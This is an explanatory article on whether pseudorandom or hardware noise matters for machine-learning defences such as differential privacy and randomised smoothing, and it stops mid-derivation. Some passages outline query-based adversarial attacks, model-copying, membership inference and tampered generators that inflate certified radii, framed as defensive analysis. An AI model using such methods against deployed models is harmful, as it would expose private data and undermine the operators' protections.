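# Pseudorandom and true random noise in machine-learning defences: whether the source of randomness matters for security

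## How noise-based defences work and what they draw their noise from

A noise-based defence protects a machine-learning system by adding random numbers to a model's inputs, training steps, internal values or outputs. The noise may hide one person's record in a training set, make a classifier's answer provably stable under small changes to its input, or make measurements less accurate for someone probing the model from outside. In most systems the random numbers come from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic algorithm that expands a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Anyone who knows the algorithm and the seed can compute the entire sequence. A hardware generator, or true random number generator, draws its bits from a physical process such as thermal noise, so it has no seed that an attacker could steal.

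Whether a defence is less secure with noise from an algorithm than with noise from a physical source depends on what the noise is for. If the noise hides a number, an attacker who can predict the noise can subtract it. If the noise is used to measure how a classifier behaves around an input, its distribution matters much more than its secrecy. When an attacker can repeat a query and average the answers, fresh noise from either source averages out equally fast.

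### Hiding one person's data

Differential privacy is a guarantee that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the probabilities of a computation's outputs. Take two neighbouring datasets D and D′, identical except for one record. A randomised computation M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

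The parameter ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so including a particular person's data makes any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. The term δ allows for rare failures of this limit. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, prefer δ to be smaller than one divided by the number of records.

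Counting is about the simplest case. Gerolimetto Fabrello, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Randomness Quality in Differential Privacy Mechanisms*, counted the people in a dataset of 10,000 and in a neighbouring dataset of 10,001. One person changes the count by at most 1, and this maximum change is called the query's sensitivity. Dividing the sensitivity by ε = 0.1 gives a noise scale of 10. The computation then adds to the count a random sample from the Laplace distribution with that scale, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The two datasets are then nearly equally likely to produce a published count of 10,006.

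The Gaussian mechanism draws its noise from a bell curve instead. The standard deviation is the sensitivity multiplied by a factor σ, and a textbook rule for ε below 1 sets σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 9.7.

Abadi and colleagues built this mechanism into the training of neural networks, in an algorithm now known as DP-SGD. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the model's error rises fastest) and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. DP-SGD picks each example for the batch at random with a small probability and computes a separate gradient for each. It then clips the gradients, shrinking any that is longer than a set bound C to length C. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every component of the sum, divides by the expected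 batch size and moves the parameters. Clipping limits the sensitivity to C. Without it, a single unusual example could move the model arbitrarily far, and no fixed amount of noise would hide its effect.

Each training step leaks a little information, so an accounting procedure adds up the privacy loss. With batches of 1 per cent of the data, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, Abadi and colleagues calculated a total ε of about 1.26 after 10,000 steps. They assumed an attacker who knows the whole training procedure, has the finished parameters and may control all the training data except the record under attack, so that record's protection depends almost entirely on the random draws.

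### Certifying a prediction

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Randomised smoothing counters such changes by classifying many noisy copies of an input and taking the majority answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much protection this buys. Suppose that Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ leads the underlying classifier to its favourite class with probability pA and to the runner-up with probability pB. Then the majority answer cannot change for any alteration of the input shorter than

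R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where length is ordinary straight-line distance and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution: it converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. R is the certified radius.

If σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then R = 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32, because the inverse normal of 0.9 is 1.28 and that of 0.1 is −1.28. For an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker staying within that radius could move a single colour value by about 82 steps out of 255, or a hundred of them by about 8 steps each, without changing the majority answer. If the classifier gave the majority answer more often, with pA at 0.99 and pB at 0.01, the radius would grow to 0.58.

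The formula depends on the shape of the noise. Shifting the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier, among all those with the observed vote shares, would lose the most votes to a given shift. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and even there the leading class keeps its majority until the shift reaches R. The overlap of two Gaussian clouds determines that distance. Noise of another shape would overlap differently, so the same vote shares would no longer justify the same radius.

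Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. The original experiments used 100 noisy copies to guess the most probable class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1 per cent chance of certifying a radius that was too large. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method classified 49 per cent of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. The theorem does not require the classifier or the noise level to be secret, so it covers even white-box attackers, who know the model's internals.

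### Frustrating attackers who send queries

Black-box attackers can only send queries and see answers. To find an adversarial example, they typically submit an input, then the same input with a small random nudge, and compare the model's scores. The difference divided by the size of the nudge estimates a slope, and with enough of these estimates the attacker can tell which direction to change the input. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied adding Gaussian noise to every incoming query as a defence. The two scores then differ partly because of the attacker's nudge and partly because the defender's noise is drawn separately for each query.

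The defence's effectiveness depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's nudge. With both at 0.01, one common slope-estimating attack still almost never failed. Larger noise slows attackers more but reduces accuracy on honest queries. Like smoothing, the defence adds Gaussian noise to inputs, but it classifies one noisy copy per query, without taking a vote or issuing a certificate. Qin and colleagues point out that a majority vote might help this kind of attacker by returning a steadier signal.

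Other defences add noise to the model's outputs. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) adds Gaussian noise to a model's logits, the raw scores it gives each possible class, when an account appears to be harvesting answers to train a copy. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies Laplace noise to logits to stop outsiders from working out whether a given text was in the training data.

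Attackers can weaken such schemes by averaging repeated answers. If each answer carries fresh noise, the mean of M answers to the same query has only 1/M of the noise variance, whatever the source of the randomness. Wang and colleagues also analyse a variant that derives the noise from a seed fixed by the input, so a repeated query gets an identical answer and the attacker learns nothing from repeating it. Determinism is an advantage here because a pseudorandom generator can reproduce the noise from the seed, whereas the defender would have to store noise from a hardware generator. The variant assumes that attackers cannot work out the seed, and they can still try many slightly different inputs.

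### From a physical source to a finished sample

These defences use large quantities of random numbers. Certifying one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with 100,000 noisy copies takes about 15 billion Gaussian samples. The US Census Bureau estimated that it would need 90 terabytes of random bytes to apply differential privacy to its 2020 census release, according to *Random Number Generators and Seeding for Differential Privacy* (Holohan, 2023). Physical sources are too slow for most work on this scale, as *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) notes, so systems usually take a small amount of physical randomness and expand it with a pseudorandom generator.

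The supply of random numbers starts with an entropy source. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an attacker is about a value. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a number that the attacker can narrow down to 1,024 equally likely candidates has ten. Operating systems gather entropy from thermal noise, the timing of keystrokes and similar events. Raw physical bits tend to be slightly biased towards 0 or 1, or correlated with neighbouring bits, so a conditioning step removes the bias and correlation. The system then takes a seed from the pool of conditioned bits.

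The seed sets the bit generator's internal state, which determines all later output. In PCG64, the default in the numerical library NumPy, the state is a 128-bit number. At each step, the algorithm multiplies the state by one constant, adds another and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third constant. It then scrambles the result into 64 output bits. Deterministic steps like these cannot add entropy, so a generator with a 128-bit seed can produce at most 2¹²⁸ different sequences, however long it runs. A 32-bit seed allows only about 4.3 billion, few enough for an attacker to try them all.

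Noise shaping converts the system's uniform bits into the Gaussian or Laplace samples that the defences above need. The Box–Muller transform, a classic method, takes two uniform numbers u₀ and u₁ between 0 and 1 and computes √(−2 ln u₀) · cos(2πu₁). With u₀ = 0.5 and u₁ = 0.125, the result is 0.83. Multiplying by σ = 0.25 gives 0.21, which smoothing would add to one colour value in one noisy copy. NumPy uses a faster method, the Ziggurat, which cuts the bell curve into slices of equal area. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) describes this method as using 8 of the 64 random bits to choose a slice, one to choose the sign and the remaining 55 to choose a position within the slice.

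Bit generators differ mainly in their security guarantees against an attacker. General-purpose pseudorandom generators such as PCG64 are designed for speed and good statistics, and someone who sees enough of their output may be able to reconstruct the internal state. A cryptographically secure generator is a pseudorandom generator whose output no feasible computation can distinguish from true randomness while its seed is secret. A common design encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on under a secret key and outputs the results. A hardware generator has no such state to reconstruct, but Dahiya and colleagues note that engineers cannot replay a run to check it, that the device may fail in ways software would hardly detect, and that its distribution can depend on its surroundings.

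Most systems combine the two approaches. Linux and Windows both use physical entropy to seed a cryptographically secure generator, then give its output to programs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator Constructions* (2025) standardises designs that combine a deterministic generator with an entropy source. A choice between "pseudorandom" and "true random" noise is therefore often a choice between an algorithm that is cryptographically secure and one that is not, and both may well take their seeds from the same physical events.

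### Distribution, unpredictability and tampering

A defence may need its noise to have three properties. The samples should follow the distribution assumed in the mathematics, the attacker should be unable to predict them, and nobody should have tampered with the source, the generator or the shaping step. Each property can hold without the others, though people often use the word "random" for all three.

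Noise can have a perfect distribution and still be completely predictable. The digits of π pass the standard statistical tests for randomness, as Holohan remarks, but anybody can look them up. Suppose an attacker knows that a count is either 10,000 or 10,001, depending on whether one person is in the data. An agency publishes a noisy count of 10,006. An attacker who has learned the seed can compute that the noise was 5, so the true count is 10,001 and the person is in the data. A histogram of the agency's noise would not reveal the problem, because predictability depends on what the observer knows. This is why Prabhu and colleagues, in their survey of what each technique needs, list a cryptographically secure generator for differential-privacy noise but only a Gaussian distribution for randomised smoothing.

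Noise made from unpredictable bits can also have the wrong distribution. Computers store real numbers with limited precision, and rounding makes some values impossible to produce. Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that these gaps in Laplace noise can let an observer tell neighbouring datasets apart, as *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025) recounts. Switching to a hardware generator would not remove the gaps if the same faulty method converted its bits into noise.

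Tampering is harder to detect, because noise can pass every practical test and still help an attacker. Sun and He (2025), in *GPM*, constructed a substitute for Gaussian noise whose values cluster in thin, evenly spaced layers along a secret direction. No efficient test can distinguish it from real Gaussian noise, assuming that certain lattice problems remain hard even for quantum computers. Someone who knows the direction can use the layers to recover much of what the noise was supposed to hide. In smoothing, where secrecy matters less, Dahiya and colleagues altered the bits inside NumPy's generator and inflated certified radii by as much as 81 times, while the generator still passed NIST's randomness tests. Even without tampering, if a programmer seeds a generator from the system clock, an attacker who can guess roughly when the program started may recover every sample.

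## Statistical quality of pseudorandom and hardware generators

Checking whether noise has the right distribution is easier than checking whether an attacker can predict it or has tampered with it. Anyone with enough output can run statistical tests on it, whatever its source. Comparisons of pseudorandom and hardware noise therefore usually start with these tests. Each generator's typical defects follow from its design.

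### How the algorithms produce bits

A linear feedback shift register is one of the simplest generators in use. At each step it outputs the bit at one end of a row, shifts the others along and fills the gap with the XOR of a few chosen bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Suppose a four-bit register starts at 1000 and each new bit is the XOR of the two oldest. It outputs 100010011010111 and then repeats. This 15-step cycle is the longest possible with four bits, because they have 16 possible states and a register of all zeros never changes. A 32-bit register can run for about 4.3 billion steps before repeating, but every output bit after the first 32 is still an XOR of earlier ones.

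The Mersenne Twister applies the same idea on a much larger scale. Its usual version, MT19937, has a state of 624 32-bit words. Each new word combines parts of two neighbouring old words with a third word 397 places further on, and a final step of shifts and XORs spreads the bits more evenly. Every output bit is an XOR of certain state bits. The sequence repeats only after 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1 steps. Vigna (2019), in *It Is High Time We Let Go Of The Mersenne Twister*, argues that such a long period is no measure of quality and requires a lot of memory, and advises against using MT19937 as a general-purpose generator.

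PCG64's rule of multiplying, adding and keeping a remainder comes from an older method, the linear congruential generator. The quality of that method's output depends on the constants. One notorious choice multiplies by 65,539, adds nothing and divides by 2³¹. Since 65,539 is 2¹⁶ + 3, its square leaves the same remainder as 6 × 65,539 − 9. Each number is therefore six times the previous one minus nine times the one before that, plus or minus a multiple of 2³¹. Successive triples, plotted as points in a cube, fall on just 15 planes.

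Good constants remove such coarse patterns but leave a subtler one. If the divisor is a power of two and both constants are odd, the lowest bit of the state alternates between 0 and 1, and the bits just above it repeat after a few steps. PCG64 hides this pattern by XORing the upper half of its 128-bit state with the lower half, then using the state's top six bits to set how far to rotate the result.

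Philox and ThreeFry are counter-based generators. They compute each number by scrambling a counter value under a key, so the thousandth number comes from scrambling 1,000, and no state evolves from step to step. Philox scrambles with multiplications and XORs, while ThreeFry uses additions, rotations and XORs. Many processors can share the work by taking different ranges of the counter. The design imitates encryption but uses fewer or simpler rounds of mixing for speed. Holohan gives the example of a related generator that applies five to seven rounds of the AES cipher, compared with ten to fourteen in AES. These generators have very good statistical quality but no cryptographic guarantee.

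### From a physical process to usable bits

A hardware generator measures something that fluctuates and turns each measurement into a bit. Yüksel, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *In-DRAM True Random Number Generation Using Simultaneous Multiple-Row Activation*, did this with ordinary memory chips. They broke the chips' timing rules to activate as many as 32 rows of memory cells at once. The cells' charges then mix on shared wires, and if the resulting voltage is near the midpoint, the sensing circuit may read either 0 or 1. The method worked in all the SK Hynix chips they tested and in none from Samsung or Micron.

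Raw bits are biased because a physical quantity seldom falls above a threshold exactly half the time, and because it drifts. When Yüksel and colleagues heated the chips from 50°C to 90°C, the entropy from opening 32 rows fell by a factor of about 1.5. Slow drift also makes neighbouring bits alike, and so does reading a circuit before it has settled from the last reading.

Conditioning repairs these faults by converting the raw bits into a shorter output. John von Neumann's method takes the bits in pairs, outputs 0 for 01 and 1 for 10, and discards 00 and 11. If the bits are independent and have the same bias, 01 and 10 are equally likely, so the output is unbiased. On average, the output is at most a quarter as long as the input.

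XORing several bits is simpler. Take three independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability 0.55, a bias of 0.05. Their XOR is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, which has probability 3 × 0.55 × 0.45² = 0.3341, or if all three are, which has probability 0.55³ = 0.1664. The total is 0.5005, so the bias falls from 0.05 to 0.0005. For n bits with bias b each, the remaining bias is 2ⁿ⁻¹bⁿ. This works only if the bits are independent. Three identical copies of one bit would XOR to that same bit, leaving the bias unchanged.

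Toeplitz hashing also works on correlated bits. It multiplies a long block of raw bits by a matrix of zeros and ones, chosen at random and constant along each diagonal, to produce a shorter block. If the engineer knows a lower limit on the entropy of the raw block, the output can be made provably close to uniform. For instance, 1,000 independent bits with a bias of 0.05 contain about 862 bits of entropy by the strictest measure, which considers only the attacker's best guess. Hashing them down to about 760 bits leaves an output within roughly 2⁻⁵⁰ of perfectly uniform. *Postprocessing for quantum random number generators* (2012) reports that raw data from a quantum source failed every standard test, partly because the measurements followed a bell curve, but passed after Toeplitz hashing.

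### A hardware failure that looked like success

Conditioning cannot help if the hardware stops producing randomness and nobody notices. Many processors supply hardware random bits through an instruction called RDSEED, which sets a flag to show whether it succeeded. In October 2025, Price (2025), in *[PATCH v2] x86/amd*, a proposed Linux kernel change, reported that RDSEED on AMD's Zen 5 processors could return zero and still signal success more than 10 per cent of the time. Price triggered the fault reliably by running two threads per core. One called RDSEED repeatedly while the other helped fill and repeatedly access about 90 per cent of the memory.

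AMD confirmed the fault in the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction and gave it a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. It scheduled fixes for late October to late December 2025, depending on the processor, and suggested that programmers use the unaffected 64-bit form or treat every zero as a failure until then.

If a 32-bit word is zero a tenth of the time, an attacker who guesses zero is right once in ten tries, so the word has about 3.3 bits of min-entropy instead of 32. On average, only 45 per cent of its bits are 1, a bias of 0.05. XORing neighbouring bits would not remove this bias, because the extra zeros fill whole words and XORing two zeros gives zero.

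Programs that call the hardware instruction directly are the most exposed, because they bypass the operating system, which mixes several sources of entropy. In the discussion that followed, Macieira (2025) planned to remove a program's direct calls to the hardware instructions, after Jason Donenfeld, who maintains Linux's random number generator, had explained that programs can draw on the system's generator forever without using it up.

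### What the test suites check

A statistical test computes a quantity from the bits, such as the number of ones, and then a p-value, the probability that truly random bits would give a result at least as extreme. *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Rukhin, Soto and colleagues, 2010) describes the NIST suite, which has 15 tests. Some count the ones in the whole sequence or in blocks. Others examine runs of identical bits, periodic patterns, short templates that occur too often, or how well the sequence compresses. The linear complexity test finds the shortest feedback shift register that could have produced a block of bits.

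A sequence passes a NIST test if its p-value is at least 0.01, so even perfectly random sequences fail 1 per cent of the time. *A Search for Good Pseudo-random Number Generators* (2018) explains that about 980 of 1,000 sequences must usually pass.

The number of sequences tested strongly affects whether a small bias is detected. A million fair bits contain 500,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 500. The XORed bits from the example above, with their remaining bias of 0.0005, would average 500,500 ones, and a single sequence would pass the counting test about 94 per cent of the time. With 1,000 sequences, about 942 would pass, which is a clear failure. With only ten sequences, where eight passes are enough, the bias would almost always go undetected.

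Some hardware studies test only small samples. *Refracted Light Interaction in Turbulent Bubbling Water (RLITBW)* (2026) reports that a generator based on light passing through bubbling water passed every applicable NIST test on ten sequences of a million bits. *Long term test of a fast and compact Quantum Random Number Generator* (2018) offers much firmer evidence, because its device ran for 71 days and the weekly average pass rate stayed above the threshold on every test.

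*TestU01* (L'Ecuyer and Simard, 2007) introduced a more demanding library of the same name, with ready-made batteries of increasing size. The largest, BigCrush, applies 106 tests to more than 2³⁸ (about 275 billion) numbers. Dieharder contains 110 tests and updates George Marsaglia's Diehard collection from the 1990s, whose small, fixed samples took only seconds to process. One of its classic tests scatters "birthdays" over a very long year and checks whether the gaps between them repeat as often as chance predicts.

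L'Ecuyer and Simard acknowledge that no battery of tests can guarantee that a generator is reliable, and that no algorithmic generator can pass every conceivable test. They distinguish bad generators, which fail simple tests, from good ones, which fail only tests that are very hard to devise or impractical to run. They treat a p-value below about 10⁻¹⁰ as a clear failure and recommend repeating the test with new output if the value is merely suspicious.

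Passing statistical tests does not show that a generator is unpredictable, because the tests use only the output and an attacker may have the seed. For example, Holohan lists the digits of π, e, √2 and most fractions with a large prime denominator as sequences that pass, though anyone can compute them. L'Ecuyer and Simard treat unpredictability as an additional concern for cryptography and gambling machines.

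### How common generators score

Dahiya and colleagues ran the NIST suite on 1,000 sequences, each a million bits long, from four unmodified generators. PCG64, Philox and SFC64 (a fast generator that mixes three 64-bit words and a counter) passed, although on one test only 977 of SFC64's sequences passed, just below the threshold. The paper also describes PCG64 and SFC64 as NIST-certified secure generators. The results cannot support that description, because neither generator is cryptographically secure.

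The fourth generator, MT19937, did surprisingly badly. None of its 1,000 sequences passed any of twelve tests, including the simple count of ones. Two other tests produced no result. However, 989 sequences passed the linear complexity test.

Other tests find almost the reverse. Antunes (2025), in *Statistical Quality and Reproducibility of Pseudorandom Number Generators in Machine Learning technologies*, ran BigCrush on 896 separately seeded streams from each of several implementations. The original MT19937 consistently failed only two tests, both of linear complexity. Exposing its linear structure takes about 40,000 bits, twice the size of its state, but NIST's software by default examines blocks of only 500 bits. In *Random Walk in a N-cube Without Hamiltonian Cycle* (2017), generators that drew their randomness from Python's Mersenne Twister passed the whole NIST suite, though this evidence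 is indirect because they processed the bits further.

The most likely explanation is the file format. Dahiya and colleagues took "raw 64-bit integers" from each generator and wrote out their binary digits as text. MT19937 has 32-bit and 64-bit versions (*Random Numbers in Scientific Computing*, 2010), and NumPy uses the 32-bit one. If each 32-bit number was written as 64 digits, half of the file would be padding zeros and only about a quarter of the digits would be ones. Any generator would then always fail the test that counts ones.

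Output format has produced odd test results in other work too. In *Reproducibility, energy efficiency and performance of pseudorandom number generators in machine learning* (2024), PyTorch's generator failed 62 of the 106 BigCrush tests when it supplied 64-bit decimals but only three when it supplied 32-bit integers. The NIST scores are therefore poor evidence against MT19937, though its linearity is a good reason not to use it for anything that needs secrecy.

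Antunes's BigCrush results also help in judging the better generators. The table gives the average number of failures per stream, first by the suite's usual standard and then counting only p-values below 10⁻¹⁵.

| Generator and implementation | Usual standard | Extreme failures only |
|---|---|---|
| PCG, original | 0.33 | 0 |
| PCG, NumPy | 0.32 | 0 |
| Philox, original | 0.38 | 0 |
| Philox, NumPy | 0.33 | 0 |
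| Philox, TensorFlow | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| MT19937, original | 2.37 | 2.00 |
| MT19937, PyTorch | 2.39 | 2.04 |
| MT19937, NumPy | 1.35 | 1.01 |

About 30 per cent of the PCG and Philox streams failed at least one BigCrush test, close to the 27 per cent expected by chance. The suite produces about 160 p-values and flags each with probability 0.002 even if the bits are perfectly random, which gives an average of 0.32 failures per stream. Antunes presents the result as a challenge to the generators' reputation for passing BigCrush. But apart from the occasional extreme failure in TensorFlow's version, PCG and Philox did about as well as ideal randomness would have, which leaves a hardware generator almost no room to do better.

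### Physical randomness in an image generator

Bao, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Securing generative artificial intelligence with parallel magnetic tunnel junction true randomness*, argue that physical randomness would make generative AI more secure. Their generator uses magnetic tunnel junctions, devices about 80 nanometres wide with two magnetic layers separated by a thin insulator. Resistance is low when the layers are magnetised in the same direction and high when they are magnetised in opposite directions. A current pulse can flip the magnetisation of one layer, and when the pulse is tuned to the right strength, heat fluctuations cause it to flip about half the time.

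The prototype has 16 junctions. In each cycle a control chip resets them all, sends each its own tuned pulse and reads the resulting resistances as bits. At 100,000 cycles a second, this yields 1.6 million bits a second. The raw bits failed 13 of the 15 NIST tests, which Bao and colleagues attribute to changes in temperature and noise in the reading circuits. After conditioning, either by XORing three raw bits or by Toeplitz hashing, the streams passed every test on 55 million bits. For comparison, a 32-bit linear feedback shift register failed the linear complexity test and a related matrix-rank test, as its design would suggest.

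Bao and colleagues then used the four bit streams as the random input to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network learns to make images that another cannot tell from real ones. They had already trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image needs 100 random numbers between −1 and 1, plus ten numbers that specify the class. Each random number used 32 bits, so an image used 3,200 random bits.

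Each random stream was used to generate 10,000 images. The streams had about the same Inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the images confidently and the images cover many classes. The best score was 10.28, compared with 11.24 for the real photographs.

Bao and colleagues found differences within classes. They measured the similarity of two images with LPIPS, a score based on the features that a neural network extracts from them, and counted any pair scoring below 0.3 as similar. Identical images score 0. For each class, they split 1,000 images into two groups and compared images between the groups. For dogs, conditioned bits led to 18.6 times fewer similar pairs than raw bits. For birds and deer, conditioned bits were only slightly better than the shift register.

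The 18.6-fold gain, which the paper's abstract describes as a reduction in "insecure outputs", compares conditioned bits with raw bits from the same 16 junctions, so it shows the value of conditioning, not an advantage of hardware over algorithms. The only pseudorandom generator in the image comparison was the shift register, which fails basic tests. Bao and colleagues generated no images with a cryptographically secure generator. They also ran no attack, so their argument linking similar images to insecurity is untested.

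The argument is that an attacker who can choose or learn the seed can work out which seeds produce which images, and that physical randomness prevents this. A cryptographically secure generator with a secret seed would prevent it too. Bao and colleagues accept that such generators are secure and object mainly to their energy use. They put it at tens to hundreds of nanojoules per bit, "over 10⁵ times" the roughly 1 picojoule they estimate for the XOR scheme. The ratio reaches 100,000 only at 100 nanojoules or more, and at 10 nanojoules it would be 10,000. The picojoule figure is a projection for a system of a million junctions, not a measurement of the prototype.

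The 15 billion Gaussian samples behind one smoothing certificate require nearly a trillion random bits, at 64 bits each. The prototype would need about a week to produce that many raw bits. At the projected rate of a gigabit per second, it would take about 16 minutes and use about a joule. A secure generator that uses 100 nanojoules per bit would need about 96,000 joules, or 27 watt-hours. The difference could matter a great deal in small battery-powered sensors, where Bao and colleagues consider the saving most important.

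### Whether the gap is large enough to matter

Controlled experiments on model training suggest that a generator below a certain quality does real damage, but that the choice among better ones makes little difference. Antunes (2025), in *The influence of the random numbers quality on the results*, swapped seven generators into the same programs and ran each combination 30 times. One program that learned to recognise handwritten digits reached 94.4 per cent accuracy with the notorious congruential generator with multiplier 65,539, and 97.4 to 97.5 per cent with all the good generators. A second digit program showed no significant differences between generators. In a simulated epidemic, only the generator with multiplier 65,539 changed the height and timing of the peak.

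A pole-balancing task was more sensitive to generator quality. The notorious generator earned an average reward of 9 out of a possible 500. Two better congruential generators earned about 72, while Mersenne Twister, PCG, Philox and the standard C function earned between 285 and 328, with no significant differences among them. One of the two generators that earned about 72 had failed only seven BigCrush tests, so even a few failures can matter in some applications.

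Comparisons of pseudorandom and physical randomness have found small and inconsistent differences. *On the Effects of Pseudo and Quantum Random Number Generators* (2019) trained 50 otherwise identical networks on each dataset, half with starting weights from a pseudorandom generator and half with weights from a quantum one. The largest gain that Antunes cites from this work is 2.82 per cent, in classifying brain recordings. Antunes also reports that Koivu and colleagues compared generators for dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. True randomness helped on some datasets and hurt on others, which would be unexpected if physical bits had a real statistical advantage.

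These experiments measured accuracy, not security, but a rough calculation suggests that the same holds for smoothing. With 100,000 noisy copies and a true vote share of 0.9, sampling error alone moves the estimated share by about 0.001. BigCrush uses an average of about 2.6 billion numbers per test, enough to measure a simple proportion to within about 0.00001. A defect large enough to distort a certificate noticeably would therefore have to be a kind that all 106 BigCrush tests miss. Tampering can produce such defects with bits from either source. So can a faulty conversion to Gaussian samples, because the test suites examine only uniform numbers.

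Differential privacy is more sensitive to bias, because its guarantee covers every possible output, however rare. If a hardware generator uses only the XOR scheme and every bit keeps a bias of 0.0005, a 53-bit number of all ones is about 1.11 times as likely as one of all zeros. In the earlier example of a noisy count with ε = 0.1, the guarantee allowed a ratio of only 1.105, so in the worst case this bias could add as much privacy loss as the whole budget allows. The typical effect is about a tenth of that, since most numbers contain roughly as many ones as zeros. Toeplitz hashing would make the bias negligible, and so would expanding a well-conditioned seed with a good pseudorandom generator.

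## What cryptography requires, and when a pseudorandom generator can replace true randomness

An attacker can use a statistical test that is not among the 106 in BigCrush. Cryptographers therefore require that no feasible test, including those not yet invented, can distinguish a generator's output from true randomness noticeably better than guessing. A generator that meets this standard can replace true randomness in almost any noise-based defence, and a short calculation bounds the resulting loss of security.

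### What an efficient test can detect

A test here is any program that reads a string of bits and outputs 0 or 1. Run it on strings from a generator, each started from a fresh secret seed, and on truly random strings of the same length. The difference between the two rates at which it outputs 1 is its advantage. Feldman and Talwar (2021), in *Lossless Compression of Efficient Private Local Randomizers*, call two sources P and Q (T, β)-computationally indistinguishable if every test D that runs in time T satisfies

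|Pr[D(P) = 1] − Pr[D(Q) = 1]| ≤ β.

A cryptographically secure generator keeps β negligible for every running time feasible for an attacker. β cannot be zero, because a test can try seeds and output 1 if one of them reproduces the string. Trying 2⁸⁰ of the 2¹²⁸ possible values of a 128-bit seed gives an advantage of 2⁻⁴⁸, or about 4 in a quadrillion.

Nobody has proved that any practical generator meets this definition. Garfinkel and Leclerc (2020) point out in *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* that confidence in the AES cipher rests on decades of study that have found no significant weakness.

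The next-bit test is an equivalent definition. A generator passes if no efficient program, given the first part of its output, can predict the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss. The four-bit shift register described earlier fails because each bit after the fourth is the XOR of two earlier bits.

Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator which passes the next-bit test passes every other efficient test too. Suppose some test has advantage a on strings of m bits, and we replace the generator's bits with truly random ones, one at a time from the end. Over the m replacements, the probability that the test outputs 1 changes by a in total, so at least one replacement changes it by a/m or more. A predictor can guess the bit at that position at random, run the test, and keep or flip the guess depending on the output. It will be right with probability at least 1/2 + a/m.

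This property matters for privacy because attackers often see some of the noise. Census tables have many cells that outsiders know to be zero, and the noisy value of such a cell is the noise itself. If the generator is secure, seeing this noise does not help anyone predict the noise in other cells.

### After an attacker reads the state

Indistinguishability assumes a secret seed, but an attacker may later read the generator's internal state from memory or from a saved training checkpoint. A generator has backtracking resistance if the attacker still cannot compute earlier output. A generator that encrypts 1, 2, 3 and so on under one permanent key lacks this property, because anyone who obtains the key can compute the whole sequence. Designers usually fix this by having the generator produce some extra output after each request, use it as the next key and erase the old one. An attacker who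 reads the current key would then have to break the cipher to recover output from earlier requests.

Once an attacker knows a generator's internal state, protecting future output requires fresh entropy. This kind of recovery is called prediction resistance. The new entropy has to arrive in a large batch. If the system mixes in ten bits at a time and produces output in between, the attacker can try all 1,024 possibilities each time, keep the one that matches the output, and still know the state.

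Devices sold as hardware generators can also have a state. According to Garfinkel and Leclerc, Intel's RDRAND instruction uses conditioned physical noise to seed AES, which produces up to 511 outputs of 128 bits from each seed. Most of RDRAND's output is therefore pseudorandom. Intel's RDSEED instruction is meant for seeding other generators.

For published statistics and trained models, backtracking resistance is usually the more valuable protection, because the generator has already produced the noise that hides people's data by the time a break-in occurs.

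### The substitution argument

Suppose a defence makes its noise from a string of random bits r, and an attacker tries to guess whether a particular person is in the data. We can combine the defence and the attacker into one program that runs the defence with r, gives the attacker the published result, and outputs 1 if the guess is correct.

This program is a test of r. It outputs 1 as often as the attack succeeds against the noise made from r, whether r is truly random or comes from a generator. If a is the largest advantage any efficient test has against the generator, the attack's success rates against true and pseudorandom noise differ by at most a.

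Suppose the noisy count uses ε = 0.1 and an attacker starts with even odds on whether the person is included. If the noise is truly random, differential privacy ensures that the attacker guesses correctly at most e^0.1/(1 + e^0.1) of the time, or 52.5 per cent. If an attack were right 60 per cent of the time when the noise came from AES, the attack and the counting program together could distinguish AES output from random bits with an advantage of at least 0.075. Cryptographers would regard that as a break of AES, with consequences far beyond statistics.

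The argument covers any defence whose success or failure an efficient program can check, including defences that involve repeated queries or model training. It compares the same defence with true randomness and with a pseudorandom generator, so any flaw in how the noise is shaped appears in both versions, and changing the source of randomness does not remove it.

### The cost in differential privacy

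For differential privacy, the argument gives a precise bound. Write M for a computation that uses true randomness and satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, and M_G for the same computation run on the generator's output. Let A be any efficient attacker who looks at the result and answers 0 or 1. For neighbouring datasets D and D′,

Pr[A(M_G(D)) = 1] ≤ Pr[A(M(D)) = 1] + a

≤ e^ε · Pr[A(M(D′)) = 1] + δ + a

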